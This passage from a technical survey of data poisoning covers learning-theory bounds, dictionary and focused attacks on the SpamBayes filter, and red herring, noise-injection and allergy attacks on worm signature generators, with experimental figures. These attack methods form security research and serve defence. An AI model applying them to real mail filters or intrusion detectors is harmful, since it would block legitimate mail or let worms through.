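Learners that see examples of only one class can be much more vulnerable. Kearns and Li analyse this case for rules that require certain yes-or-no features to have particular values. With n features and a target error of e, the share of poisoned examples that the learner can tolerate is less than e / (n − 1), which is 0.1% for 101 features and a target error of 10%. The attacker adds a fake kind of input that appears as often as each of many rare but genuine kinds. The learner cannot reject them all without making too many errors on genuine inputs, and it has no counterexamples to show which kind is fake. This result concerns a simple class of rules, but it suggests that anomaly detectors trained only on normal activity may be vulnerable too.

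### When the attacker knows the input in advance

A limit on the average error does not protect a single input, such as the rival's bid, because the error on one input barely affects the average. The attacker also has the advantage of knowing the input before choosing the poison.

Suppose there are 50 unrelated and equally common kinds of message, with 200 training examples of each, and an attacker can change 100 of the 10,000 examples, or 1%. Relabelling 100 examples of one kind splits that kind evenly between the two labels, so the learner can only guess. An attacker who doesn't know which message comes next can spoil predictions for only one kind, or 2% of messages. But an attacker who knows the message in advance can relabel 100 examples of its kind, so every message is vulnerable, even though no single poisoned dataset affects more than 2% of them.

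Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, measure this vulnerability by what they call adversarial risk:

Pr[ there is an S′ that differs from S in at most ηn examples and gives x the wrong label ]

Here S is a clean training set of n examples, and x is a random test input. In this definition, the attacker chooses S′ after x is drawn, so the poison can be different for every input.

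Their theorems use the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of labels. For a single cut-off on a line, with A always above it, d is 1, and for linear classifiers with p features it is p + 1. The main results apply to the realizable case, in which some rule in the class makes no errors on clean data:

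- Upper bound: there is a constant c₁ > 0 such that, for every class with VC dimension d and every η between 0 and 1, some learner has an adversarial risk of at most c₁ηd. This holds for every realizable distribution and every n ≥ 1/η.
- Lower bound: there is a constant c₂ > 0 such that, for every non-trivial class with VC dimension d and every η between 0 and 1, there is a realizable distribution on which every learner has an adversarial risk of at least min{c₂ηd, 1/100}. This holds for every n ≥ 1/η.

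A class is non-trivial if it contains two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. Below the cap of 1/100, the best achievable risk grows in proportion to both the attacker's share and the flexibility of the rules, d, but the limit on average error does not depend on d. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constants, so the theorems show how the risk grows but do not give a usable percentage for a real system.

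The learner behind the upper bound limits the influence of each example by dividing the training data into about 7ηn parts, training a separate model on each, and taking a majority vote. With 10,000 examples and a 1% budget, that makes about 700 models, and the 100 replaced examples can affect at most 100 of them. The attacker can therefore change the outcome only where the vote is fairly close. However, each model learns from only about 14 examples, which is too few for a flexible class of rules, so d appears in the bound.

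Hanneke and colleagues separate a model's ordinary error rate from the chance that an attacker can change its prediction. Adversarial risk is at least as large as either one and at most their sum. A filter that delivers every message is perfectly stable but useless. An accurate filter may still make many predictions that a few examples could reverse, and a test of accuracy alone would not detect this.

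Real data are rarely realizable, because even the best rule makes some errors. Hanneke and colleagues show that, on some non-realizable distributions, an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least about twice as many errors as the best rule. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that randomized learners can do better. The smallest excess error they can guarantee over the best rule is about √(dη), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, even if the attacker can see their random numbers. When the share η is small, this guarantee is much weaker than the ηd of the realizable case. With d = 1 and a 1% share, √(dη) is 0.1 and ηd is 0.01.

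These are worst-case results, and some inputs are easier to protect than others. According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, as Suya and colleagues summarise it, the number of poisoned examples a dataset of size N can tolerate for a given input is proportional to N/m, where m is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs to get that input right. An input that takes 1,000 examples to learn would tolerate about a tenth as much poison as one that takes 100. The conjecture would explain why unusual inputs are easy targets, but it is hard to apply to a particular system because m is usually unknown.

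### What makes the damage broad

The same amount of poison can do very different amounts of damage to the same kind of model. Suya and colleagues tested four leading attacks on linear classifiers without any defences, adding 3% as many poisoned examples as there were clean ones. On most datasets the four attacks did about equally well, but the results varied greatly between datasets. These are the figures for the strongest attack on a linear support vector machine, a standard type of linear classifier:

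| Dataset | Error before (%) | Increase (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room for poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Handwritten digits, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Census records, high or low income | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Photographs, dog or fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
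| Enron email, spam or legitimate | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron email without borderline messages | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Kearns and Li's limit for this amount of poison is an error rate of 3%. The increase in error was close to that for the first three datasets and more than ten times as high for the Enron emails. Low error before the attack did not mean that a model was safe. Removing the 3% of messages nearest the decision boundary cut the initial error on Enron from 2.9% to 0.2%, but the attack then did slightly more damage than it had with those messages included. The census model was wrong about a fifth of the time before the attack, and the attack barely increased its error.

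The last two columns help explain the difference. Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured along the direction that the clean model uses to tell them apart. Spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and room for poison is the range that permitted examples can cover along the same direction. The calculation includes only inputs that the clean model classifies correctly. When the classes overlap or lie close together relative to their spread, a small shift in the boundary changes the predictions for many inputs. When the room for poison is large, each poisoned example can shift the boundary further.

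Suya and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error of a poisoned linear classifier:

error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × (largest loss that the room for poison allows)

The poisoned model minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so its total cannot exceed the clean model's total on the same data. The loss is never smaller than the error rate it stands in for, so this total also limits the poisoned model's error rate. If the loss on a single poisoned example is at most 5, then 3% poison adds at most 0.15 to the limit. If that loss can reach 50, the poison can add 1.5, and a limit above 1 guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

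The optimal attack is known exactly for a one-dimensional model with two bell-shaped classes. It puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong label at each end. A small amount of poison only shifts the boundary, but enough to reverse the classifier's direction makes it get wrong nearly everything it used to get right. For classes four standard deviations apart, a reversal would raise the error rate from 2.3% to 97.7%. Wider separation between the classes makes a reversal more damaging but also harder to achieve.

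Limiting the room for poison helped only modestly on the email data. After Suya and colleagues applied two filters that remove outlying examples, the attack raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with a rise from 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters. The filters increased the ratio of separation to room from 0.01 to 0.11 but left the overlap between the classes almost unchanged. Suya and colleagues suggest that better features could reduce this overlap by moving the classes further apart. They call their findings correlations, although in a preliminary test on the digits 1 and 7, gradually changing one factor gradually changed the vulnerability.

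Email filters are also vulnerable because, like many text classifiers, they get much of their evidence from features that appear in only a few training examples. If a word occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam, ten poisoned messages containing it are enough to make it look more typical of spam. Huang and colleagues point out that rare words are the easiest to influence, as with the token scores in SpamBayes, but are also less likely to appear in future mail. The attacker can partly overcome this trade-off by putting thousands of words into each poisoned message. Most future messages will then contain some of those words, and many small changes to their scores can add up to a wrong prediction.

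Limited capacity, meaning too few parameters to represent exceptions, also makes damage spread. The nearest-average classifier could not treat the ten examples at −43 as a special case, so its boundary moved for every input. A more flexible model could learn that inputs near −43 belong to A without changing its other predictions. However, the same flexibility would let it learn a single wrong answer at 1.2, which is what an integrity attacker wants. The bound for targeted poisoning also grows with d. Replacing a simple model with a more flexible one may therefore reduce the risk of a general failure but make a narrow one easier to cause.

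## Spam filters: blocking all mail or one message

SpamBayes learns one score for each word, so the words an attacker chooses determine how much mail the poisoning affects. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues exploited this in two attacks, one on legitimate mail in general and one on a single message.

### From word counts to a verdict

SpamBayes breaks the header and body of each message into tokens, most of which are words. For each token w it calculates a raw score from four counts:

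P_S(w) = ( N_S(w) / N_S ) / [ N_S(w) / N_S + N_H(w) / N_H ]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. The score is 0 for a word found only in legitimate mail, 1 for a word found only in spam, and 0.5 for a word that occurs in the same share of both. Robinson, who explains the method in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, compared shares so that a message would not look more suspicious merely because its recipient gets a lot of spam.

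A word that has appeared in one spam and nowhere else would have a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. The filter therefore mixes the raw score with a prior, the score it assumes for a word it knows nothing about:

f(w) = [ s / (s + N(w)) ] · x + [ N(w) / (s + N(w)) ] · P_S(w)

Here x is the prior, s is its strength, and N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w. Robinson suggests starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1. The word seen in one spam then scores 0.75. The prior's weight falls quickly as N(w) grows, to 1/21 for a word seen in 20 messages.

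To classify a new message E, SpamBayes takes at most 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of merging the results of several statistical tests:

H(E) = 1 − χ²₂ₙ( −2 Σ log f(w) )

S(E) = 1 − χ²₂ₙ( −2 Σ log (1 − f(w)) )

I(E) = [ 1 + H(E) − S(E) ] / 2

Here n is the number of tokens used, and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which converts each sum into a probability. When most token scores are near 0, H is near 0 and S is near 1, so the message score I is near 0; when most are near 1, I is near 1. A message with strong evidence of both spam and legitimate mail scores about 0.5, as in Robinson's example of a spam that one friend forwards to another while they are discussing spam.

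SpamBayes classifies a message by comparing its score with two thresholds. By default, according to Nelson and colleagues, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if the score is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Users can change both thresholds, and Meyer, a SpamBayes developer, gives the lower default as 0.20 in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*. The thresholds are asymmetric because losing a legitimate message is worse than receiving spam. Meyer reports that typically 1% to 5% of messages are labeled unsure, few enough for people to look through.

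### Why rare words are the weak point

Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, with a prior of 0.5 and a strength of 1. An attacker sends 100 messages that all contain certain chosen words, and the filter trains on them as spam, which is the correct label. The scores of three such words change as follows:

| Word | Legitimate messages containing it | Spam containing it | Score before | Score after |
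|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2,000 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Rare | 20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| New | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

For the rare word, the raw score after the attack is

(100 / 5,100) / (100 / 5,100 + 20 / 5,000) = 0.83

and smoothing hardly alters it. The common word already occurred in 500 spams, so another 100 make little difference.

The attack puts each chosen word into 100 of 5,100 spams, or about 2%. Any chosen word that had never occurred in spam, and occurs in less than 2% of legitimate mail, now counts as evidence of spam. Since the formula compares shares, an attacker has to send more messages to a larger mailbox, but not a larger share. About ten attack messages would have nearly the same effect on an inbox of 1,000. Barreno (2008) extended the SpamBayes experiments in the thesis *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* and likewise found that the size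 of the training set had minimal impact on the results.

New words are the most vulnerable, because there is no legitimate mail containing them to offset the spam. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a spammer who puts a chosen word in spam just before legitimate senders start to use it. Its examples include the title of an upcoming film. The name of a company bidding for its first contract with a customer would be equally vulnerable.

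Most messages contain several rare words. If 5,000 words each occur in 0.4% of legitimate mail, the average legitimate message contains 20 of them. Rare words include the names of colleagues, customers and products, and they are often the filter's best evidence that a message is legitimate. Many common words occur about equally often in spam and legitimate mail, so their scores fall in the band that the filter ignores. Fisher's method also multiplies the scores together, so scores near 0 carry the most weight in judging whether a message is legitimate. Poisoning a rare word therefore replaces strong evidence that a message is legitimate with evidence that it is spam.

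A simplified message shows how the changes add up. Suppose the filter judges it on ten rare words, each with a score of 0.02 before the attack and 0.83 if the attacker included it:

| Poisoned words, out of ten | Message score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | Legitimate |
| 4 | 0.09 | Legitimate |
| 5 | 0.20 | Unsure |
| 7 | 0.49 | Unsure |
| 8 | 0.74 | Unsure |
| 9 | 0.95 | Spam |
| 10 | 0.99 | Spam |

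Poisoning a few words does not get a legitimate message blocked, because the other words still count towards classifying it as legitimate. The attacker has to poison most of the words that affect the filter's decision, either by targeting the whole vocabulary or by knowing what the message will contain.

### The dictionary attack

The first approach is the dictionary attack, in which every attack message contains a huge list of words. Nelson and colleagues tested it on a public collection from 2005, built around the emails of the energy company Enron, with 52,790 spam messages and 39,399 legitimate ones. They drew sample inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They divided the messages into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once (ten-fold validation). The attack messages had empty headers because a real attacker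 has less control over a message's header than its body.

The researchers compared three word lists. The first was Aspell, an English spelling dictionary with 98,568 words, and the second held the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an older network of discussion groups. The third contained every token that could appear in future mail, to simulate an ideal attack that no real attacker could write. When 101 messages containing the Usenet list made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

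The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary even though it was shorter. The two shared about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list also contained slang and common misspellings, which people use in real mail. An attacker thus gains more from knowing how the victims write than from adding more words.

Barreno and colleagues later published a fuller breakdown for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, in which a 1% share is only about ten attack messages:

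| Word list | Legitimate mail accepted | Legitimate mail unsure | Legitimate mail marked as spam | Spam marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The attacked filters caught more spam than the healthy one because the attack raises the scores of words in all kinds of mail. An operator who tracked only the share of spam caught would think the filter had improved. Users would notice that it had become worse, since with the Usenet list, more than half of their legitimate mail no longer arrived normally. 29% of their legitimate mail went to the unsure folder, which usually saves people from searching through their spam.

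Counting messages understates the attack's size. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at a 2% share, the attack messages held over six times as many tokens as the original mail. At 1%, they still held about three times as many. The 2% figure implies that an ordinary message had about 290 tokens and that one carrying the Usenet list was some 300 times as long.

A limit on message length would therefore force the attacker to send many more messages. In the earlier example, each rare word had to appear in 100 attack messages. If the filter learned from no more than 1,000 tokens per message, covering 90,000 words 100 times would take 9,000 messages, nearly as many as the inbox originally held. The extra spam would also weaken the effect, leaving the rare word at 0.64 instead of 0.83. An attacker could respond by using fewer, better chosen words.

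### The focused attack

The focused attack uses only words that the attacker expects in one future message. Nelson and colleagues modelled a contractor who wants to block a rival's bid. They picked 20 legitimate target messages at random and trained the filter on 5,000 others, half of them spam. For each target, they added 300 attack messages containing the words that the attacker had correctly guessed would be in it. (They call this 16% of the original mail, but 300 of 5,000 is 6%.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently.

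That was enough because the scores of words in the attack rose sharply, while the scores of words left out of it fell slightly. The omitted words' scores fell because the attack increased the total number of spams. If the attacker had left out the common word from the earlier example, its score would have fallen from 0.200 to 0.197, since it would occur in 500 of 5,100 spams. The omitted words still count as evidence that the message is legitimate, but hardly more strongly than before.

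Barreno and colleagues tested 35 focused attacks on the smaller inboxes, again with about ten attack messages each:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Accepted | Unsure | Marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

Guessing 30% of the words changed the verdict for 70% of targets, but nearly always to unsure. Nelson and colleagues count an unsure verdict as almost as bad as a false positive. This is fair after a dictionary attack, which fills the unsure folder. A focused attack would leave the folder small, so somebody who checks it would probably find the bid. The attacker needs to know most of a message's words to hide it reliably, which is easier when bids follow a common template.

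The strength of the focused attack varies between the group's reports. With 100 attack messages, an inbox of 5,000 and half the target's words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time in the 2008 paper and nearly 100% of the time in Barreno's thesis, published a month later. The headers may explain the difference. Both studies copied them from real spam, and Barreno describes making sure that they correctly described the attack message's body. A mismatch could have kept the filter from reading the attack words properly. The thesis results also rest on more trials, 200 for each setting, so they are probably the better guide.

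### One method, two kinds of failure

Nelson and colleagues show that both attacks solve the same problem. Let a be the attack message, m the next legitimate message, and p the attacker's beliefs about which words m will contain. The attacker chooses a to achieve

max over a of E[ I_a(m) ], with m drawn from p

where I_a(m) is the score that m receives once the filter has trained on a. Adding a word to the attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Including another word therefore never hurts the attacker.

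An attacker who knows nothing about the next message does best by including every word, which is the dictionary attack, but one who knows its exact content needs only the words in it. The two attacks differ only in the choice of words, since the learning algorithm, the label on the attack messages and the way the scores change are the same in both cases.

If attacks are classified by how much mail they affect, the dictionary attack is an availability violation and the focused attack is an integrity violation. Nelson and colleagues instead classify them by the type of error they cause, and call both availability attacks. Reject On Negative Impact, a defence that discards training messages that make a filter worse at classifying known mail, caught every dictionary message but few of the focused ones, because those had too little effect on other mail.

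Poisoning can also cause the opposite error, in which this kind of filter lets spam into the inbox. In the book chapter *Misleading learners*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2009) added a third attack on SpamBayes that does this. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, had already done it to a related type of filter. He flooded the filter with spams that each contained a single random string of letters. These raised the total count of spam without containing any of the usual spam words, so the filter scored those words as slightly less typical of spam. The effect was very weak, since it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spams delivered, or about 3,400 for each one.

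### Have attackers done this?

Mason (2008), a filter developer, responded to the 2008 paper on the SpamBayes mailing list in a post headed *interesting paper*. He pointed out that a very similar attack had been public since 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use it since then. He also wondered how large the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each one. He still thought Reject On Negative Impact might be worth adding.

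In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added about 100 words to every spam message in a collection of 2,893 messages, choosing them at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. Their results imply that the share of legitimate mail wrongly marked as spam rose from about 3.6% to 9.8%. The poisoned messages were of ordinary length, but they included all of the spam, which was a sixth of the collection.

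The same paper gives a reason why spammers would not use this method. Filling spam with words that filters are learning to distrust makes that spam easier to catch, so each spammer would do better to let others do the poisoning. Stern and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains from cooperation but each gains more by defecting. They add that a filter already trained on years of clean mail would change only slowly.

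This argument is a strong objection to spammers using the dictionary attack to make money, since they would lose deliveries now in the hope that users eventually switch off their filters. It does not apply to the focused attack, because the contractor is not selling anything by email, needs no cooperation from anyone, and can succeed even if nobody reads the attack messages.

The way people used SpamBayes also made it a harder target than the experiments suggest. Nelson and colleagues assumed an organisation that trains one filter on everyone's mail. According to Meyer, the great majority of users ran it as a personal filter, and the developers advised them to train it only on its mistakes and on unsure messages. A filter trained this way should stop learning from an attack once it recognises the attack messages as spam. The first copies could still get into the training data, because a message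 full of ordinary words may well look legitimate or unsure. Some other filters, such as SpamAssassin, use a learner like this as only one of several components, which would weaken the attack further.

Opinions on whether poisoning worked also followed commercial interests in those years. Graham-Cumming noticed that companies selling statistical word-based filters said it did not work, while companies selling other kinds of filter said it did. His review of the experiments up to 2006 concluded that poisoning was real, but either impractical or possible to defeat. The SpamBayes results weaken the claim that it was impractical, since a few long messages did what had previously seemed to need thousands.

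Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The attackers wanted Gmail to deliver their spam, not to block legitimate messages. This is an integrity violation by type of error, and also by breadth as long as the filter kept working for other mail.

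These attempts answer only part of Mason's objection. They confirm that spammers have the motive and means to tamper with training data on a large scale. However, they relied on false labels, whereas every attack message in the 2008 experiments was correctly labelled as spam. Bursztein does not report how much spam the attempts let through. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so misleading one classifier would have had a limited effect.

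The contractor's aim more closely resembles what Bursztein calls feedback weaponization, the abuse of reporting tools to get legitimate content treated as harmful. He cites a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, and a 2017 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. Neither example involves email, but both show that people attack rivals through systems that act on user feedback.

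Reports from 2025 and 2026 offer little new evidence of poisoned mail filters. The review *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes the SpamBayes experiments but deals mostly with evasion. In *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых* (July 2026), Antipov reported that text salting, a trick from the 2000s that pads a message with irrelevant text, had fooled an AI mail filter. This is also evasion, but it could accidentally lead to poisoning. If users report salted messages as spam and a filter learns from those reports, it starts to treat the harmless words in the padding as suspicious, much as in the 2004 experiment.

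Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*, describes a programme that lets approved American political committees bypass Gmail's usual spam filtering from September 8, 2026, if their spam rate stays below 0.3%. If that rate depends on recipients' complaints, opponents could try to push a committee over the limit with about three false reports per 1,000 messages. This attack would exploit a fixed rule without changing any training data, and Horne does not report that anyone has tried it.

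The lack of reported cases is better evidence about the dictionary attack than about the focused one. A filter that suddenly blocked half of a company's legitimate mail would produce complaints within hours, and someone could still find the oversized messages in the training data. A successful focused attack would block one expected message, and the recipient might assume that the rival had decided not to bid.

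## Intrusion detection: missed attacks or blocked traffic

An intrusion detector watches network traffic for attacks. If its operator lets it block connections automatically, a false alarm can take a service offline, whereas a legitimate message blocked by a spam filter usually lands in a folder where someone can still find it. Researchers have poisoned intrusion detectors to make them miss attacks and to make them block harmless traffic. In one case, the same poison can cause either error, depending on a setting the operator chose.

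### Learning a signature from suspicious traffic

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine through a flaw in their software. Many detectors recognise worms by signatures, which are sequences of bytes that occur in a worm's traffic and, ideally, nowhere else. In the early 2000s, network operators wrote signatures by hand. Kim and Karp (2004) point out in *Autograph* that this took hours or longer, by which time a worm could have infected much of the internet. They cite simulations in which half of the vulnerable machines could be saved only if patching began before 5% were infected.

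Autograph writes signatures automatically. It looks for outside computers that try to connect to several addresses where nothing answers, because worms often search for victims this way. It treats each of these computers as a scanner for 24 hours and stores whatever the computer sends over successful connections. Autograph then cuts the stored traffic into blocks, counts how many connections contain each block, and publishes the most common blocks as signatures. It ignores blocks that came from only one address, and the operator can list strings that it must never use. In a simulation with monitors on 63 networks, Autograph with one setting produced a signature before a new worm had infected 2% of vulnerable machines, and none of its signatures matched harmless traffic.

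Autograph works best when copies of a worm share long stretches of code. A polymorphic worm scrambles most of its code differently in each copy and keeps only the few short sequences it needs to exploit the flaw. A later system, Polygraph, looks for combinations of these short sequences, called tokens. It can learn several kinds of signature from a pool of suspicious traffic and a pool of innocuous traffic. A conjunction signature matches only traffic that contains every token on a list. A Bayes signature gives each token a score, much as SpamBayes does, and matches traffic whose total score passes a threshold.

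In both systems, the author of the worm also writes much of the training data.

### Red herrings: letting the worm through

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) attacked their own system, Polygraph, a year after publishing it. *Paragraph* showed that an attacker could mislead the learner by choosing the other content the worm carried, even if every suspicious sample was worm traffic and every label was correct.

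In the red herring attack, the worm includes tokens it does not need. A conjunction signature lists every token that all the samples share, so it lists the unneeded ones too. Later copies of the worm that leave out even one of them get through.

One version of the attack is random. Each copy includes each of α spurious tokens with probability p. After the learner has seen s samples, about αp^s of the tokens have appeared in all of them and are therefore in the signature. A new copy matches only if it happens to contain every one of these, so the expected share of copies that the signature misses is

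F(s) = 1 − p^(αp^s)

With 400 spurious tokens and p = 0.995, this gives:

| Samples seen by the learner | Copies missed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 500 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

Newsome and colleagues checked the formula by adding spurious tokens to a real web server exploit, training Polygraph on the results and testing each signature on 1,000 new copies. The measured rates agreed with the predictions.

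In the other version, every copy starts with all 400 spurious tokens, and the worm drops one each time the defenders publish a new signature. The detector then misses every copy until it has seen 400 samples. This version is more damaging but harder to carry out, because the worm has to detect when a new signature is in use.

Both attacks only delay the learner, as long as it keeps its old samples, but a delay may be enough for a worm. Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines while the learner watched 1,000 addresses and distributed each new signature instantly. An unblocked worm infects about 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable machines between samples. Without red herrings, Polygraph needs five samples, and the worm infects 0.5% of the machines. If the learner needs 400 samples, the worm infects 33% (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). With the random version at p =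 0.999, the worm infected 30.5%.

Hamsa, a competing system, was less vulnerable because it stops adding tokens once a signature rarely matches harmless traffic. With the settings in the table, it missed 5% of copies after 100 samples, while Polygraph missed 70%.

### Correlated outliers: a choice between two failures

Bayes signatures resist red herrings because they do not require any particular token. Newsome and colleagues therefore designed the correlated outlier attack, which makes some legitimate traffic match the signature more closely than the worm does.

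A token's score in a Bayes signature is the share of suspicious samples that contain it, divided by the share of innocuous samples that do. Polygraph multiplies the scores of all the tokens it finds in a connection. It then sets the threshold so that at most a chosen percentage of the innocuous pool exceeds it.

The attacker needs a group of tokens that usually occur together in one minor type of legitimate request. Suppose ten such tokens appear together in 5% of legitimate requests, and each copy of the worm carries three of them chosen at random. Each token then occurs in 30% of the suspicious samples and 5% of the innocuous ones, so its score is 6. A legitimate request of that type contains all ten tokens and scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

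A copy of the worm scores only 6³, or 216, from its three spurious tokens. If its real tokens occur together in 0.007% of legitimate traffic, they multiply that score by about 14,000, to roughly 3 million. The legitimate requests therefore score about 20 times as high as the worm.

Any threshold low enough to catch the worm now also blocks 5% of legitimate requests, and any threshold high enough to spare those requests misses every copy of the worm. If the operator allows at most 1% false positives, Polygraph will let the worm through. If the imitated requests made up only 0.5% of traffic, Polygraph would block them under the same limit. Huang and colleagues call this an availability attack because it can make the filter block harmless traffic, but Newsome and colleagues expect that most sites would rather miss the worm.

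Unlike a red herring attack, this one keeps working as the learner collects more samples, because the proportions stay the same. The attacker cannot see the innocuous pool and has to guess how common the tokens are in it, but a rough guess is enough. In this example, the legitimate requests would still score higher than the worm if they made up 7% of traffic.

Other pattern-extraction algorithms share these weaknesses with Polygraph. *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, a presentation on the theory of such attacks, extends earlier results on individual systems to this whole class of algorithms. It attributes the problem to the resemblance between a worm's true tokens and spurious ones. An attacker can increase this resemblance to cause either many false positives or many false negatives.

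### Deliberate noise

Newsome and colleagues assumed that the pool of suspicious traffic contained only worm traffic, but the programs that collect suspicious traffic make mistakes. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate a pool in which 80% of the traffic was unrelated to the worm. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, tested whether it could still do so when an attacker designed the unrelated traffic.

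In their attack, each copy of the worm also sends its victim one or two fake connections, which resemble the worm but lack the bytes it needs to exploit the flaw. A collector that watches for scanning stores everything from the infected machine, including the fakes, and so does a honeypot, a decoy computer that exists to be attacked.

Polygraph tries to separate worms from noise by grouping similar connections before it writes conjunction signatures. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose shared tokens match the smallest amount of harmless traffic. Perdisci and colleagues exploited this by giving each fake connection some random strings from its own copy of the worm. These strings hardly ever occur in legitimate traffic, so Polygraph pairs the copy with its fake. The signature for the pair then consists of strings that the next copy will not contain. Perdisci and colleagues also gave the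 fakes text fragments fairly common in legitimate web requests, to mislead the Bayes signature.

Polygraph's code was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version from the published description. Their innocuous pool held 100,459 web requests from a university network, and they simulated a worm based on a known exploit for the Apache web server. Each trial used five copies of the worm. An attack succeeded against conjunction or ordered-token signatures if none of them matched the worm, and against the Bayes signature if it could detect the worm only with more than 1% false positives. The table shows how often the attack defeated each kind of signature, using two sets of text fragments.

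| Signature | Set 1, one fake per copy | Set 1, two fakes | Set 2, one fake per copy | Set 2, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73% | 89% | 65% | 95% |
| Ordered tokens | 60% | 73% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44% | 62% | 20% | 85% |

The results come from 45 trials for set 1 and 20 for set 2. Perdisci and colleagues conclude that 50% noise, or one fake per copy, can prevent Polygraph from producing useful signatures most of the time. Their figures support this for most of the individual signature types. But an operator could use whichever signature worked, and at 50% noise the attack defeated all three types in only 44% of trials for set 1 and 20% for set 2. Defeating all three in a majority of trials took two fakes per copy, or 67% noise, which is still below the 80% that Polygraph was supposed to tolerate.

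In a separate test with ten copies of the worm and one fake for each, the Bayes signature caught every copy but also matched 11.7% of the innocuous pool. Raising the threshold any further made it miss every copy.

A collector would keep out fake samples if it ran the vulnerable program and checked whether incoming traffic took control of it. Newsome and colleagues point out that this would not stop their own attacks, in which every sample is a real worm.

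### Allergy attacks: blocking a chosen service

An attacker can block a service without using a worm. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, described how to turn a signature generator into an "active agent" of a denial-of-service attack on the network it protects. They called this an allergy attack, after the immune system's reaction to harmless substances.

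Huang and colleagues describe an attack on Autograph, a system that generates signatures for filtering malicious traffic. The attacker's computer scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected. The computer then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests for a particular resource, such as a company's order page. Autograph finds the content that these requests have in common and publishes it as a signature. Any filter that uses the signature blocks real customers' requests for the page.

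Two of Autograph's safeguards make this harder. It ignores content that comes from only one address, so the attacker needs at least two. The operator's list of forbidden signatures protects common content, but only if someone thought to include it. The list might not cover an order page that went online after the operator wrote it. Checking new signatures against a stored sample of normal traffic has the same weakness.

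Kim and Karp had foreseen a related trick, in which an attacker fakes the source address of a scan to make someone else's computer look infected. They suggested answering each apparent scan and waiting for a valid reply, which a computer using a false address normally could not give. That check would not stop an allergy attack from machines the attacker controls, because they can reply like any other computer.

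The three attacks on signature learners compare as follows:

| Attack | What the signature wrongly includes | What goes wrong | By error type | By breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red herring | Tokens that later copies leave out | One worm gets through | Integrity | Integrity |
| Correlated outlier | Tokens from one type of legitimate request | The worm gets through, or those requests are blocked | Either | Integrity if the request type is rare |
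| Allergy | Content of a chosen service | Nobody can reach that service | Availability | Integrity if it is one service among many |

A network that offers only one service would lose everything to an allergy attack, which would then be an availability violation under both definitions.

### Why blocking raises the cost of a false positive

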